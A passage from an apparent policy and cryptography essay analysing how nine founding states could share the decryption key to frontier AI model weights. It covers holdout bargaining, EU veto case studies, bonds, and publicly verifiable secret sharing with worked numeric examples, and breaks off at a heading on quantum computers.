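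The project could do that in several ways. It could replace two of the Five Eyes with countries that have weaker ties to Washington, although MacAskill chose the founders largely for political feasibility and the United States might object. It could keep all nine members but give the Five Eyes only three shares between them, which New Zealand and Canada would dislike. Or each country could choose which office holds its share with independence in mind. Five signals-intelligence agencies that work together every day are more likely to act together than a Canadian court, a British parliamentary committee and an American cabinet department. This option changes no country's weight, and it may be the easiest to negotiate.

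Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a bloc. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) presents a statistical method that groups countries by their UN votes and income per head. If the method were applied to nine rich democracies, income would tend to put them all in one group, which wouldn't help with seating them. A negotiator would do better to start from treaties, shared suppliers and past joint operations, and to use votes as a check.

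### What data would settle it

The most useful record would list decisions in which all nine governments faced the same burdensome request and could refuse, with each government's answer and its date. Examples include requests to adopt export controls or sanctions, share intelligence, or let weapons be passed on to a third country. Governments hold most of these records, and the founders could pool them confidentially during the negotiations. Researchers could then count how often one founder refused when another did, separately for requests aimed at rivals and requests aimed at allies.

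If two states each refuse 10% of the time, both will refuse 1% of the time if their decisions are independent, and 1.9% of the time if the correlation between them is 0.1. Distinguishing those rates with reasonable confidence takes about 500 decisions for a single pair. The Assembly held 95 recorded votes in 2024, so about five years of votes would be enough, but there have never been 500 comparable decisions on sanctions. The best available evidence could therefore miss a correlation large enough to raise the best threshold from six to seven.

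The founders could collect some data of their own by decrypting a dummy file every month. They would soon learn whether outages and lost shares tend to happen together, and which suppliers cause them. They would learn less about deliberate refusals, because a government has no reason to refuse a dummy file, and nothing about collusion. They can only guess how correlated decisions to collude would be, and that guess matters more than the 10% chance of each founder joining. At six-of-nine, halving every founder's chance of joining to 5% would lower the chance of a release by the Five Eyes and one partner from 3.4% to 0.9%, while full independence would lower it to 0.0064%.

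## Can a single state demand payment for its share?

When all nine founders can contribute, it takes four of them to block a six-of-nine decryption. But if three have lost their shares, been cut off or already refused, decryption needs all six of the others, and any one of them could ask for something in return for its share. Economists call such a state a holdout. How much it can get depends mostly on how many spare shares the others can use.

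### What a holdout can get

Suppose that decrypting a model requires six shares and is worth 90 units, which the contributing states can divide as they like. Fewer than six shares are worth nothing.

If all nine founders are available and one demands payment, the other eight can decrypt without its share because the scheme needs only six, so the holdout earns nothing.

If three founders are absent, an equal split would give each of the remaining six 15. But suppose five have agreed and the sixth holds out. Neither side can decrypt without the other, so if both can wait equally long, they might well split the 90 evenly, with 45 for the holdout and 9 for each of the other five. Each of the six can make the same calculation, however, and six demands of 45 add up to 270, three times the amount available. The deal then fails, although all six would have preferred 15 to nothing.

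With seven founders available, there is one spare share. If two states hold out for payment separately, each can undercut the other, so the price falls towards what it costs a state to take part. If they hold out together, they can again take 45 between them.

This example assumes that everyone knows what access is worth, that states can pay one another, that the five bargain as one, and that every demand is final. The last assumption is the most doubtful. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (2026) studies a game in which one member at a time proposes a group and a division of its gains. It proves that, in equilibrium, nobody delays if adding members to a group never reduces its gains or makes it unable to act. Six-of-nine meets that condition. Suppose a founder chosen at random proposes a division, all six must accept it, and each rejection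 shrinks the value by 10%. The proposer keeps 22.5 and offers the others 13.5 each, which they accept. So well-informed governments should reach a deal, although an unequal one. A deal is less likely if they misjudge one another or have promised voters not to give way.

The table shows how often a holdout would have this opportunity if each founder independently has a 10% chance of being absent.

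| Threshold m (of 9) | Spare shares with all nine available | Chance that no spare share is left and everyone present is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.74% |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 17.2% |
| 8 | 1 | 38.7% |
| 9 | 0 | 38.7% |

### Repetition, linked issues and deadlines

The other five states have a reason to refuse if the same six need one another for every later decryption. Paying leaves each of the five with 9 every time. If they refuse once, they get nothing that time, but they get 15 each afterwards if the holdout then gives up. In that case, refusing is better for them as long as they expect at least two more decryptions. But the holdout also has a reason to look stubborn. In the two-party bargaining model in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022), deals come late because the parties want a reputation for obstinacy.

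When the negotiation is linked to other issues, the 90 units can be a poor guide to the price. A holdout may want something unrelated to the model, such as a tariff cut, that is worth more to it than it costs the others. If the others can credibly threaten the holdout with a loss of 30 units on another issue, its advantage shrinks.

Deadlines help whichever side loses less by waiting. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers. When the offers come in quick succession, each side's share is proportional to the other side's rate of loss. If the five lose 10% of the value for each month of delay and the holdout loses 5%, the holdout gets two-thirds of the total, or 60 units. A founder with its own frontier model could wait much longer than the others.

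### Why a holder would contribute at all

Cryptographers have asked the more basic question of why a self-interested holder would ever send its share, even if nobody were bargaining. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that each holder wants first to learn the secret and second to have as few others as possible learn it. They also assume that all holders broadcast their shares at the same moment.

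Consider one founder under six-of-nine:

- If four or fewer others broadcast, nobody can recover the key whatever this founder does.
- If six or more others broadcast, everybody can recover it whatever this founder does.
- If exactly five others broadcast, this founder can stay silent, add its own share to theirs and recover the key. The other three silent founders can do the same, but the five that broadcast can't. If this founder broadcasts too, everyone recovers the key.

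Staying silent is therefore never worse for a holder than sending its share, and is sometimes better, so rational holders send nothing and nobody learns the key. Repeating the exchange doesn't help if the holders know the maximum number of rounds, because nobody has a reason to send anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Halpern and Teague solve this by randomising the exchange. In a simplified version, the shares exchanged in each round have a one in four chance of giving the real key and otherwise give a dummy, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. If anyone stays silent, the others stop for good. Suppose only six founders still have their shares, and each values learning the key together at 10 and learning it alone at 30. A silent holder has a one in four chance of 30, worth 7.5 on average, so it does better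 to send its shares and get 10. The exchange takes four rounds on average.

Spare participants also help, though less reliably. According to *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011), sending is not an equilibrium when exactly the required number of players take part, and it is an unstable equilibrium when more do. If seven founders are sending, one gains nothing by stopping alone, but if two stop, they both learn the key and the other five don't.

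### Buried treasure and shared access

The main criticism is that few secrets are like this. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (Desmedt and Slinko, 2019) argues that Halpern and Teague's preferences fit heirs who each hold part of a map to a pot of gold, where every extra person who reads the map reduces the others' portions. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) says that researchers assume holders want to keep others ignorant mainly to prove impossibility results, and its own protocols don't need that assumption.

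Desmedt and Slinko instead consider a secret that benefits everyone once enough holders use their shares, though each contributor has to give time or take on responsibility. Their examples include a city council that authorises a project, and the Soviet rule that two of three top officials had to activate their nuclear suitcases to launch a missile.

Suppose access requires six contributors and is worth 10 to each of the nine founders, and contributing costs 2. If exactly six contribute, each of them ends with 8, and one that stopped would save 2 but lose 10. The other three have 10 each and would lose 2 by joining in, so six contributing is stable. Nobody contributing is also stable, because a founder that contributed alone would lose 2 and get nothing. The danger in this model is that everyone waits for somebody else, which a deadline and a rota could probably fix.

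The same numbers limit what a holdout can charge. If one of the six contributors demands 45, one of the three idle founders can replace it at a cost of 2. Spare shares therefore protect the other contributors as long as the holders of those shares are willing to use them, even if they normally don't.

The preferences that Desmedt and Slinko assume seem closer to those of founders that all run the model inside secured hardware, since one country's use takes little from another's. Those that Halpern and Teague assume better fit access to the weights themselves, because a government might gain a great deal from having the only readable copy. The founders can avoid the silent-holder problem by sending their decryption shares to a trusted device that produces the output for everyone or for nobody. Desmedt and Slinko think that threshold decryption requires such a device.

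In their model, holders may also withhold their shares for a good reason, because they expect the result to be harmful. A payment or penalty that gets every holder to contribute would remove that protection.

### Holdouts in the European Union

The European Union's 27 members must agree unanimously on sanctions, enlargement and some budget matters, so any one of them can block a decision in these areas. Michal Ovádek of University College London counted 48 vetoes, including 21 by Hungary and seven by Poland, according to *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026). The true number of holdouts is higher, because states also win concessions by threatening a veto (Ovádek, 2025).

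The largest recent case was a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. In December 2025 the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia agreed to let the other EU countries borrow the money as long as they didn't have to take part. According to Večernji list's *Prva pobjeda Petera Magyara*, the others could make the loan as a smaller group but still needed all 27 governments to change a budget rule so that the EU budget could guarantee it. In February 2026 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, vetoed that change, accusing Ukraine of delaying repairs to a damaged pipeline that carried Russian oil to Hungary.

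The EU approved the loan on 23 April, about two months after the veto, according to Global News' *Ukraine gets US$106B loan package from EU after Hungary changes vote*. By then the oil was flowing again and Orbán had lost an election on 12 April, so it is hard to tell which of the two ended the dispute. Gamereactor's *EU has failed to unlock the €90bn Ukraine loan this Thursday* reported that EU officials had offered to pay for the repairs, but Gamereactor is a video-game site and a weak source for this. In CBS News' *Hungary drops veto, clearing path for $106 billion EU loan to Ukraine*, a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman said some defence projects had run short of money in the meantime.

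Greece was compensated more openly in July. The European Commission had proposed a 21st package of sanctions on Russia on 9 June, according to Investor.bg's *ЕС не успя да одобри 21-вия пакет санкции срещу Русия*. The cap on the price of Russian oil was about to rise unless governments froze it, so the other states had reason to avoid delay. Greece objected to a ban on carrying Russian liquefied gas. ČT24's *Zástupci zemí EU podpořili další sankce proti Rusku. Řecko ustoupilo* explains that Greek shipowners have about a fifth of the world's merchant fleet and feared losing the business to other countries.

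The governments agreed on 23 July, after 44 days, and diplomats said an exemption for Greek shipping firms had removed the last obstacle. Other governments had sought changes earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* reports that Bulgaria kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the blacklist and that Portugal and France objected to a ban on Russian fish. Austria wanted frozen Russian money released to compensate one of its banks, according to Dagens' *EU's new Russia sanctions*.

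At a summit that ended on 27 November 2026, the EU failed to agree on another loan to Ukraine, of €45 billion. Twenty-four members supported it, but the guarantee again needed all 27. The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) reports that the Czech prime minister wanted €3.2 billion restored to his country's budget allocation first. Hungary's new government said it couldn't afford to take part, while Slovakia doubted that Ukraine would ever repay the money. UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026) adds that Slovakia had promised not to block the loan. The immediate cause of the failure was that Germany, the largest payer, wanted every member to take part. Its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, refused to approve the EU's next seven-year budget unless all 27 joined the loan.

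Concessions also seem to lead to further demands. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic wanted the same exemption they had received from the €90 billion loan, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push*. Patrick Müller, a professor in Vienna, had warned that giving way to "hostage taking" creates "incentives to do it in the future" (Euronews, 2026).

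The EU has found ways around a single veto, but most of them wouldn't work with a shared key. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room while the other leaders took a decision he opposed. Euronews (2025) reported that the others have also issued most of their statements on Ukraine as the "EU-26". Twenty-six governments can sign a statement without Hungary, but under a unanimous key scheme they would need Hungary's share to use the key.

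### Four remedies, against one state and against a bloc

Founders could protect themselves with spare shares, payments agreed in advance, bonds that a state loses if it refuses, or rotation of the shares.

| Remedy | Against one holdout | Against a bloc of four under six-of-nine |
|---|---|---|
| Spare shares | Works while at least one is left | Needs four, and six-of-nine has three |
| Payments agreed in advance | Cover the cost of taking part, but don't stop a demand for more | The same |
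| Bonds | Work if they are large enough | Small ones work if the bloc wants money, but probably not if it wants to deny access |
| Rotation | Works if the others act before the spares run out | Fails, because five states can't issue new shares |

Spare shares are the simplest protection because they remove a single holdout's bargaining power. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026), which models threshold signatures and similar systems, calls the number of spare shares the slack. With a slack of d, it takes d + 1 holders acting together to cause a delay, so one holder can do it alone when there is no slack. *Sei Giga* (2025), the white paper of a blockchain project, advises designers to keep some slack. European Liberal Forum (2026) suggests that a veto in the EU should need about five member states.

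The founders could create more spare shares by lowering m, which would make an improper release easier, or by adding key-holders. Seven-of-eleven has four spare shares. On the usual 10% assumptions, it has a 1.6% chance of being left with no spare share, compared with 4.5% for six-of-nine. Its chances of improper release (0.0023% against 0.0064%) and blockage (0.28% against 0.83%) are also lower. These gains depend on the two new members deciding independently of the rest, so adding two more close allies of Washington would give much less protection.

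Slack also lets a founder express doubts without stopping the others. Bouton argues in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* that groups make better decisions when members can abstain without vetoing, because abstaining lets them signal bad news about a proposal. Under a six-of-nine threshold, up to three founders could withhold their shares as a warning without stopping decryption. Bouton's argument is about information, so it doesn't show how much slack would prevent extortion.

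Payments agreed in advance work best when states are reluctant to contribute. If contributing costs a state 2, a fee of 3 for each of the first six valid shares gives founders a reason to act quickly, but it won't satisfy a pivotal state that thinks it can get 45. The draft treaty in MacAskill's proposal, as Forethought sets out, shares the project's profits in proportion to investment, so a founder would know its entitlement before any dispute. But states can still break agreements, as Hungary did in February 2026 with one from December 2025.

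A bond makes breaking the agreement expensive. In the example, a holdout expects 45, where an equal division would give it 15. Suppose it must pay a bond of 30 to the other five if there is no deal. An even split of the gains from a deal is still worth 45 to the holdout, but measured from a loss of 30, so it ends up with 15. If the bond goes to nobody, it must be 60 to have the same effect.

A much smaller bond can deter a bloc that only wants money. Four founders that bargain together against the other five would take 45 of the 90, or 11.25 each, compared with 10 each if all nine split it equally. A bond of 1.25 each, paid to the others, would remove that gain. But if the United States and three allies wanted to deny somebody access, they might accept losing even a large bond to do so.

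The bond would have to be much larger if it were also meant to deter a release. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) calculates how much a group must stand to lose to make leaking a shared key unprofitable. If the key keeps working, the bond must cover all the group's possible future gains from it. If each key works for only one period, the bond need only cover the most profitable period. Suppose a leaked key is worth 10 units a year for ten years, and each year counts for 10% less than the year before. A lasting key then needs a bond of about 65 units, and a key that changes every year needs one of 10. Leaked weights are like the lasting key, because nobody can make them expire.

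Collecting a bond from a government is also difficult. The EU has frozen about €210 billion of Russian state assets, but Belgium, where most of them are held, has blocked their seizure for fear of liability. When the EU made some of Hungary's funding conditional on the rule of law, the money became something to bargain over. According to Heinz and Batista Cabanas, most countries that used the veto as leverage wanted concessions on frozen funds and rule-of-law disputes.

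Even if the founders could prove who refused, they would also have to decide which refusals deserve a penalty. Euronews (2026) notes that the EU has no formal way to distinguish a veto that protects a vital interest from one used as leverage on something else, and governments always claim to be protecting a vital interest. A founder that refused because it thought the model was dangerous would lose the same bond as one that refused to extort payment. The other founders might even request reckless decryptions to collect the bond. The founders could limit these problems by applying bonds only to running the model inside secured hardware, where they can stop after a mistake, and letting every state refuse a release without penalty.

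Rotation, in which the founders reshare the key among a changed set of holders, has to happen early. Under six-of-nine, any six founders can issue new shares that leave out a lost or uncooperative member and bring in a replacement. Once only six are available, resharing needs all of them, and a holdout can demand payment for that too. This is another reason for the founders to replace the first missing share immediately. They could also encrypt each new model under a new key, so that a holdout's old share gives it no leverage over later models.

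### How much slack would be enough

A six-of-nine threshold still works if up to three founders withhold their shares, whether they are absent or holding out, such as one absent founder and a bloc of two holdouts. The founders need to know how many of them are likely to be absent (a) and how many are likely to hold out together (k) at the same time.

Monthly test decryptions would give a fairly good estimate of the absence rate, a. At the assumed rate of 10%, exactly three founders would be missing about once every 22 months, so ten years of tests would show this five or six times. Running some tests without notice would be more useful, since governments will make an effort to attend scheduled ones.

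Estimating k is harder because one state's open veto can hide other states' opposition. The Irish Times' *Breakthrough on EU's €90bn Kyiv loan gives Zelenskiy a 'great day'* (2026) reports that while Orbán was blocking Ukraine's membership talks, sceptical governments in Paris and Berlin could avoid the blame. *Hungary drops veto of Ukraine's EU membership* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that his successor's government dropped the veto in June, but Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reported a new one in September. A designer who counted only the state that cast the veto would have set k at one, when the right number may have been three or more.

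The EU's internal negotiating records would help if researchers could see every demand each government made, including those it dropped because another government was already blocking. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 moved some EU decisions from unanimity to a qualified majority, under which at least four states must combine to block. Researchers could compare how often governments extracted unrelated concessions on those decisions before and after the change. If groups of four rarely formed to demand payment, three spare shares would probably be enough, as long as the founders replaced missing shares quickly. If such groups formed often, the founders would need more key-holders from outside the likely blocs.

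## Can publicly verifiable secret sharing show which state refused?

A bond on refusal works only if the founders can prove who refused. Publicly verifiable secret sharing lets anyone check both the dealt and the returned shares, so it can prove that a particular state sent a false share. But a government that wants to block a decryption without admitting it will probably send nothing, and the scheme can't prove that the silence was deliberate.

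Shamir's scheme gives no evidence in either case. When State 2 reported 1 instead of 0 in the earlier example, the states got the wrong key and could not tell whose number was bad. State 2 could also have blamed the dealer for giving it a bad share. Markus Stadler introduced publicly verifiable schemes in 1996 to settle such disputes. Schoenmakers's *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (1999) gave a much simpler and faster version.

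### Dealing the shares in public

The scheme can use the same small numbers as before. Any two of three states can recover the secret, the dealer's line is 5 + 3x (mod 11), and States 1 and 3 have the shares 8 and 3. Published numbers are again mod 23. The scheme needs two bases, here 2 and 3, chosen so that nobody knows which power of one gives the other. (With numbers this small anyone can find it.)

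1. Each state picks a private key and publishes 3 raised to that power as its public key. State 1 picks 4 and publishes 3⁴ = 12. State 3 picks 2 and publishes 3² = 9.
2. The dealer publishes commitments to its line, which are 2 raised to each of the line's two numbers: 2⁵ = 9 and 2³ = 8. They fix the line, so the dealer can't change it later.
3. The dealer publishes each state's share in encrypted form, by raising the state's public key to the share: 12⁸ = 8 for State 1 and 9³ = 16 for State 3.

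The dealer must now prove that the encrypted shares lie on the line it committed to. Anyone can use the commitments to work out 2 raised to State 1's share, which is 9 × 8 = 72, or 3 mod 23. The dealer must prove that the exponent that turns 2 into 3 also turns 12 into 8. Such an exponent is called a discrete logarithm, so this is a proof that two discrete logarithms are equal.

In words, the proof works as follows. The dealer picks a random number to disguise the share and publishes both bases raised to it. It then receives a challenge that it could not predict, and replies with a single number that mixes the share, the disguise and the challenge. The reply fits both bases only if the same share is behind both, and the disguise keeps the share hidden. With the numbers above:

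- The dealer picks 5 as the disguise and publishes 2⁵ = 9 and 12⁵ = 18.
- The challenge is 3.
- The dealer replies with 5 − 8 × 3 = −19, which is 3 mod 11.
- Anyone can check that 2³ × 3³ = 9 and that 12³ × 8³ = 18.

In each check, the first number is the base raised to the reply, and the second is the public result raised to the challenge. A dealer that had used two different exponents could answer only one of the eleven possible challenges. With the much larger numbers used in practice, such a dealer's chance of passing is negligible.

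The dealer computes the challenge by putting the published numbers through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable number, so nobody has to be present to issue it. The dealer can't control the result, and anybody can repeat the check years later.

For a six-of-nine scheme, the dealer publishes 25 numbers: six commitments, nine encrypted shares and 10 for the proof. At today's usual sizes, they total less than a kilobyte. The dealer knows the secret, but whoever encrypts the weights already has them in readable form.

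### What the dealer can no longer do

If the laboratory that trained the model gave four allies useless shares, they would look like a blocking coalition when they later failed to help with a decryption. Under Schoenmakers's scheme, every founder can check all nine encrypted shares before the model goes into service. Because of this check, a state can't credibly claim afterwards that it received a bad share.

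The proofs don't show that the shared secret unlocks the weights. In the example the secret is 3⁵ = 13, and the dealer uses a hash of it to mask the key to the weights. A dishonest dealer could mask a useless key, and then six valid shares would not unlock the weights. The founders could show that their own shares were valid, so suspicion would fall on the dealer.

The states never have to generate a key together. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Its Use in Threshold Cryptography* (Schoenmakers, 2020) describes this as a major advantage over threshold decryption, because a dealer can choose a new set of participants for each secret. Each founder could register one public key and use it to receive a share of every new model, and a founder that joined later would only need to register its own key.

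The method also works when some states have several shares or a veto, because Schoenmakers's proofs extend to any scheme that computes shares by adding and multiplying by fixed numbers. The remainder-based scheme for unequal members is not one of these, but Shehata and colleagues say it can also be made publicly verifiable with a larger broadcast.

### Returning a share

State 1 decrypts its share by raising it to the inverse of its private key. The inverse of 4 mod 11 is 3, so it computes 8³ = 6, which is also 3⁸. State 3 computes 16⁶ = 4, which is 3³. Neither state learns or needs the exponents 8 and 3. Shamir's scheme combines the shares of States 1 and 3 as seven times the first plus five times the second. Because the shares are now exponents, the states compute 6⁷ × 4⁵ = 13, which is the secret.

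State 1 must also prove that 6 is the correct share. It does this by showing that the same private key, used as an exponent, turns 3 into its public key and its returned share into its encrypted share. Here the private key is 4, since 3⁴ = 12, the public key, and 6⁴ = 8, the encrypted share. If State 1 returned 2 instead, 2⁴ would be 16 rather than 8, and no single number would satisfy both conditions. This is the same kind of proof that the dealer gives.

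Each state also has to sign what it returns. Otherwise anyone could send a false share in Germany's name and use the failed proof to blame Germany.

### Sending the shares to one recipient

Schoenmakers designed the scheme partly for electronic voting, where participants publish their decrypted shares so that everyone can compute the result. Doing this with model weights would be disastrous, because once six states had published their shares, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt it. The best protection against a host cutting off access is to store copies in many countries, which would increase this risk.

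*CALYPSO* (Kokoris-Kogias, Alp and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for sharing confidential data that avoids this. A reader first posts a request to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The trustees who hold the shares check that the reader is authorised, then send their shares encrypted under the reader's public key.

In the example, suppose the recipient is a secured chip with private key 3 and public key 3³ = 4. State 1 picks a random number, 2, and posts 3² = 9 and its share multiplied by 4², which is 6 × 16 = 96, or 4 mod 23. Only the chip can recover the 6, by raising 9 to its private key to get 16 and then dividing 4 by 16.

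State 1 then needs a longer proof, since nobody can see the 6 to check it. It must show that it encrypted a number to the chip's public key, and that its own private key links that number to the 8 the dealer published. Anyone can verify this without learning the share. The chip learns State 1's share of this model but not its private key, so the shares of other models remain safe.

Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues also warn that an outsider could copy the published encrypted shares, post them as a new secret with itself as the authorised reader, and trick the trustees into decrypting them. Their system prevents this by tying the proofs to the list of authorised readers. The founders would similarly want each request and proof to name the model, the recipient's key and the vote that approved the decryption.

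Speed would not be a problem. Their prototype took between a fraction of a second and 17 seconds with 16 to 128 trustees.

### What the proofs add in the six-of-nine example

Even without proofs, the founders could use error correction to find false shares. The valid shares lie on a curve of degree five, and two different curves of that degree have at most five points in common. Suppose all nine states respond and one share is false. The true curve passes through eight of the nine points, while any other curve of that degree passes through at most six (five valid shares and the false one). The founders can therefore identify the true curve and see which share is not on it.

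With two false shares, the true curve passes through seven points. A false curve might also pass through seven, the two false points and five true ones, so the founders could not always tell which curve was right. In general, each false share uses up two spare shares under error correction, but only one with proofs, because the founders know which share to discard.

| States that respond | False shares that error correction can handle | False shares that proofs can handle |
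|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

As before, trial and error on the encrypted file would also find the false shares, with at most 84 groups of six to try. But whoever ran the test would need all nine shares, and outsiders would have to trust that person's account of which were false. The test also identifies nobody if four states send false shares, because no group of six can then open the file. The founders most need an answer in that case, and the proofs would still identify all four states.

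Verification is slower than simply combining shares, but the difference matters only to busy computer systems. Malkhi and Szalachowski (2022), in *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG*, put verifiable threshold decryption with six of 16 holders at about 3.5 milliseconds. They prefer a method that takes about 50 microseconds, in which the dealer signs a hash that fixes all the shares in advance. Only someone who sees a share can use the hash to check whether it was altered, so this method suits the chip better than the public.

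A failed proof is strong evidence, although it shows only that someone with the state's signing key posted a false share. The state could blame a thief or saboteur, but it could hardly blame a software error, because its own computers can run the same check before posting. A government that wants to block a decryption therefore has little reason to send a false share when it could send nothing.

### Why nobody can prove a refusal from silence

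Suppose Germany says that it sent its share to a data centre in Texas, and the operator says that nothing arrived. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can't resolve such a dispute if they see only what the two sides report, because not sending a message and pretending not to have received it look exactly the same.

Their work is on blockchains, where a group of machines must keep agreeing on new entries and operators want to fine machines that delay the others. A state that votes twice can be identified from its two contradictory signed messages, but silence produces no such evidence.

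*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a group can still identify its silent members without ever accusing an honest one. Messages must arrive on time more than half the time, and fewer than half of the members must be hostile. The group also needs a deadline, because without one a missing message might still be on its way.

The method needs repeated tests because a communications failure could explain a single missed deadline. Suppose the founders hold 12 monthly tests and are confident that communications worked in at least seven. If most of the witnesses record State 4 as absent from six tests, communications failures can explain at most five of those absences, so State 4 was silent at least once when its message would have got through.

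The second condition exists because the accusers might be lying. If five of nine founders are hostile, they can all swear that State 4 sent nothing, and their word outweighs that of the other four. *SoK* (2026), a survey of designs for one family of blockchain protocols, restates this limit for protocols that keep their records consistent during network failures. Once half of the members are hostile, such a protocol can't assign blame for a stall, even if every message arrives on time. So if all eight other founders fell out with the United States, they could blame it for a failure they had caused.

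Even when both conditions hold, the method shows only that a state didn't respond. In the theory, an honest member always responds when messages get through, so silence is a fault by definition, but a ministry could also be silent because of a power cut.

### A record, a deadline and rehearsals

The founders can narrow the possible explanations for a missing share by agreeing in advance on where shares go. Each state should post its share to a common record as well as to the chip, which is safe because the share is encrypted. Outside witnesses, such as non-founding members or an international organisation, should each keep a copy of the record. Cheng and colleagues note that their impossibility result does not apply when there are trusted monitors, since a monitor can see whether a message was sent.

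Witnesses will sometimes miss a message, so one witness's word should not be enough to accuse a state of refusing. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, 2% of messages went astray. When a machine could be accused because slightly more witnesses than the tolerated number of faulty ones had not heard from it, 91.2% of the honest machines were wrongly accused. When a majority of witnesses was required, 0.002% were. Each witness could also publish a signed list of the shares it has received, so that the others could pass on any it lacked.

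A state should have several ways to respond. It could post a signed receipt for the request within a day, and later a share or a signed refusal with reasons. The record would then support different conclusions:

| On the record at the deadline | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share | The state contributed | Whether it has also helped somebody in secret |
| Share that fails its proof | Somebody with the state's signing key sent a false share | Whether its government ordered this |
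| Signed refusal | The state refused | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Signed receipt, then nothing | The state knew about the request | Refusal, or an outage or sabotage since the receipt |
| Nothing | No message reached the witnesses | Refusal, outage, sabotage or a blocked message |

The deadline should leave a state time to send its response another way if its usual connection fails. A re-encrypted share with its proof and a signature is about 220 bytes, or some 450 characters, so an embassy could deliver it on paper or an official could read it out over the telephone. A cut cable is therefore a poor excuse for missing a 72-hour deadline, though it may be the most likely explanation for missing a ten-minute one.

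The monthly rehearsals would also help the founders interpret a state's silence. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that State 4 will silently refuse a contested decryption. If State 4 has missed one rehearsal in ten, its silence on the day raises that estimate to about 53%. The estimate rises to 85% if it has missed one in 50, and to 96% if it has missed one in 200.

Schoenmakers's scheme makes rehearsals easy and safe. A dealer can share a meaningless secret under the states' existing public keys, and each state then returns its share with a proof. Each state uses the same private key that protects its shares of real models, so the test shows that the key still works without involving any weights. This is better evidence of a working key than the yearly photographs from the people who hold recovery shares for the internet's root key.

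Rehearsals have two weaknesses. Sabotage is more likely during a real dispute than during a drill, so a state's rehearsal record makes its silence in a crisis look more suspicious than it is. A government might also miss rehearsals on purpose so that missing a real request would look normal. The founders could respond by replacing any key-holder that missed too many rehearsals, whatever its excuse.

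### Whether being named would deter a state

Naming the state that refused does little if that state is willing to refuse openly. Hungary cast its vetoes in the European Union under its own name, and a US official confirmed that Washington had ordered the cut-off in June 2026. A public record of those decisions would have added no new information.

Exposure should matter more to a state that wants decryption blocked but doesn't want the blame. While Hungary was blocking Ukraine's EU membership talks, sceptical governments elsewhere could keep quiet. A record with one entry for each state would make that harder, because every founder would have to contribute, refuse or be visibly absent. But a reluctant state could wait until four others had refused and decryption was impossible, then post a valid share to look cooperative.

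The founders could remove that option by collecting sealed responses. Each state would post a hash of its response before the deadline and reveal the response afterward, so no state could change its answer after seeing the others'. A state that posted a hash but failed to reveal its response would find it hard to blame an outage, since it had clearly been ready to answer. This adds a second round of messages, which could also go missing.

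Publishing the record would show rivals which models the founders were trying to use, and it would expose a small state that refused on safety grounds to pressure from larger ones. The founders could instead share the record only with the witnesses and open it in a dispute, since an arbitrator could still verify the proofs later. They could also hide the recipient. The system of Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues can log a disguised version of the recipient's public key and reveal the real one only in an audit.

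Even with proof, the founders would have to judge whether a refusal was wrongful. In CALYPSO, trustees who return invalid shares lose money they deposited, while those who stay silent go unpaid. A similar division seems sensible for states. The founders could punish false shares heavily, since no honest state needs to send one, and respond to silence by asking questions or replacing the key-holder.

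### Six founders that decrypt in private

The record would not reveal collusion between states. The encrypted shares are public, so six founders could each decrypt their own, exchange the results over a private line, and recover the key without posting anything. In the small example, States 1 and 3 would only need to tell each other their decrypted shares, 6 and 4.

Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues promise that nobody can read a secret without leaving a trace in the log, but they assume fewer dishonest trustees than it takes to decrypt. That assumption is reasonable for a company's documents. For model weights, the threshold is meant to make it difficult to form a coalition large enough to decrypt them, and such a coalition could do so without leaving a trace. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that nobody has decrypted the weights.

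Traceable secret sharing deals with smaller conspiracies. Suppose State 1 puts its share, 8, into a device and sells it. The buyer types in State 3's share, and the device outputs the key. An investigator with the device can type in made-up shares for State 3. An input of 0 gives 7 × 8 = 56, or 1 mod 11, and an input of 1 gives 6. Under Shamir's scheme, the output rises by 5 if the device contains State 1's share and by 9 if it contains State 2's, so the investigator knows that State 1 sold its share.

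A practical scheme must also protect honest states from false accusations. In plain Shamir sharing, the dealer knows every share, so it could build the device itself and frame State 1. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which adapts the idea to quantum information, requires both properties. It also covers participants who submit forged shares during recovery. Honest participants get proofs that anyone can check, which clear them and leave only the forgers as suspects.

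That paper's guarantees cover only groups smaller than the threshold. A group that has reached the threshold can recover the secret from its own shares and leak it, which may leave nothing to trace. Under six-of-nine, tracing might expose up to five founders, or officials in them, who passed shares to an ally or a spy. Tracing also requires the investigator to find the device, and a thief who already has enough shares would use the key once, copy the weights and throw the device away.

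### Quantum computers and permanent records

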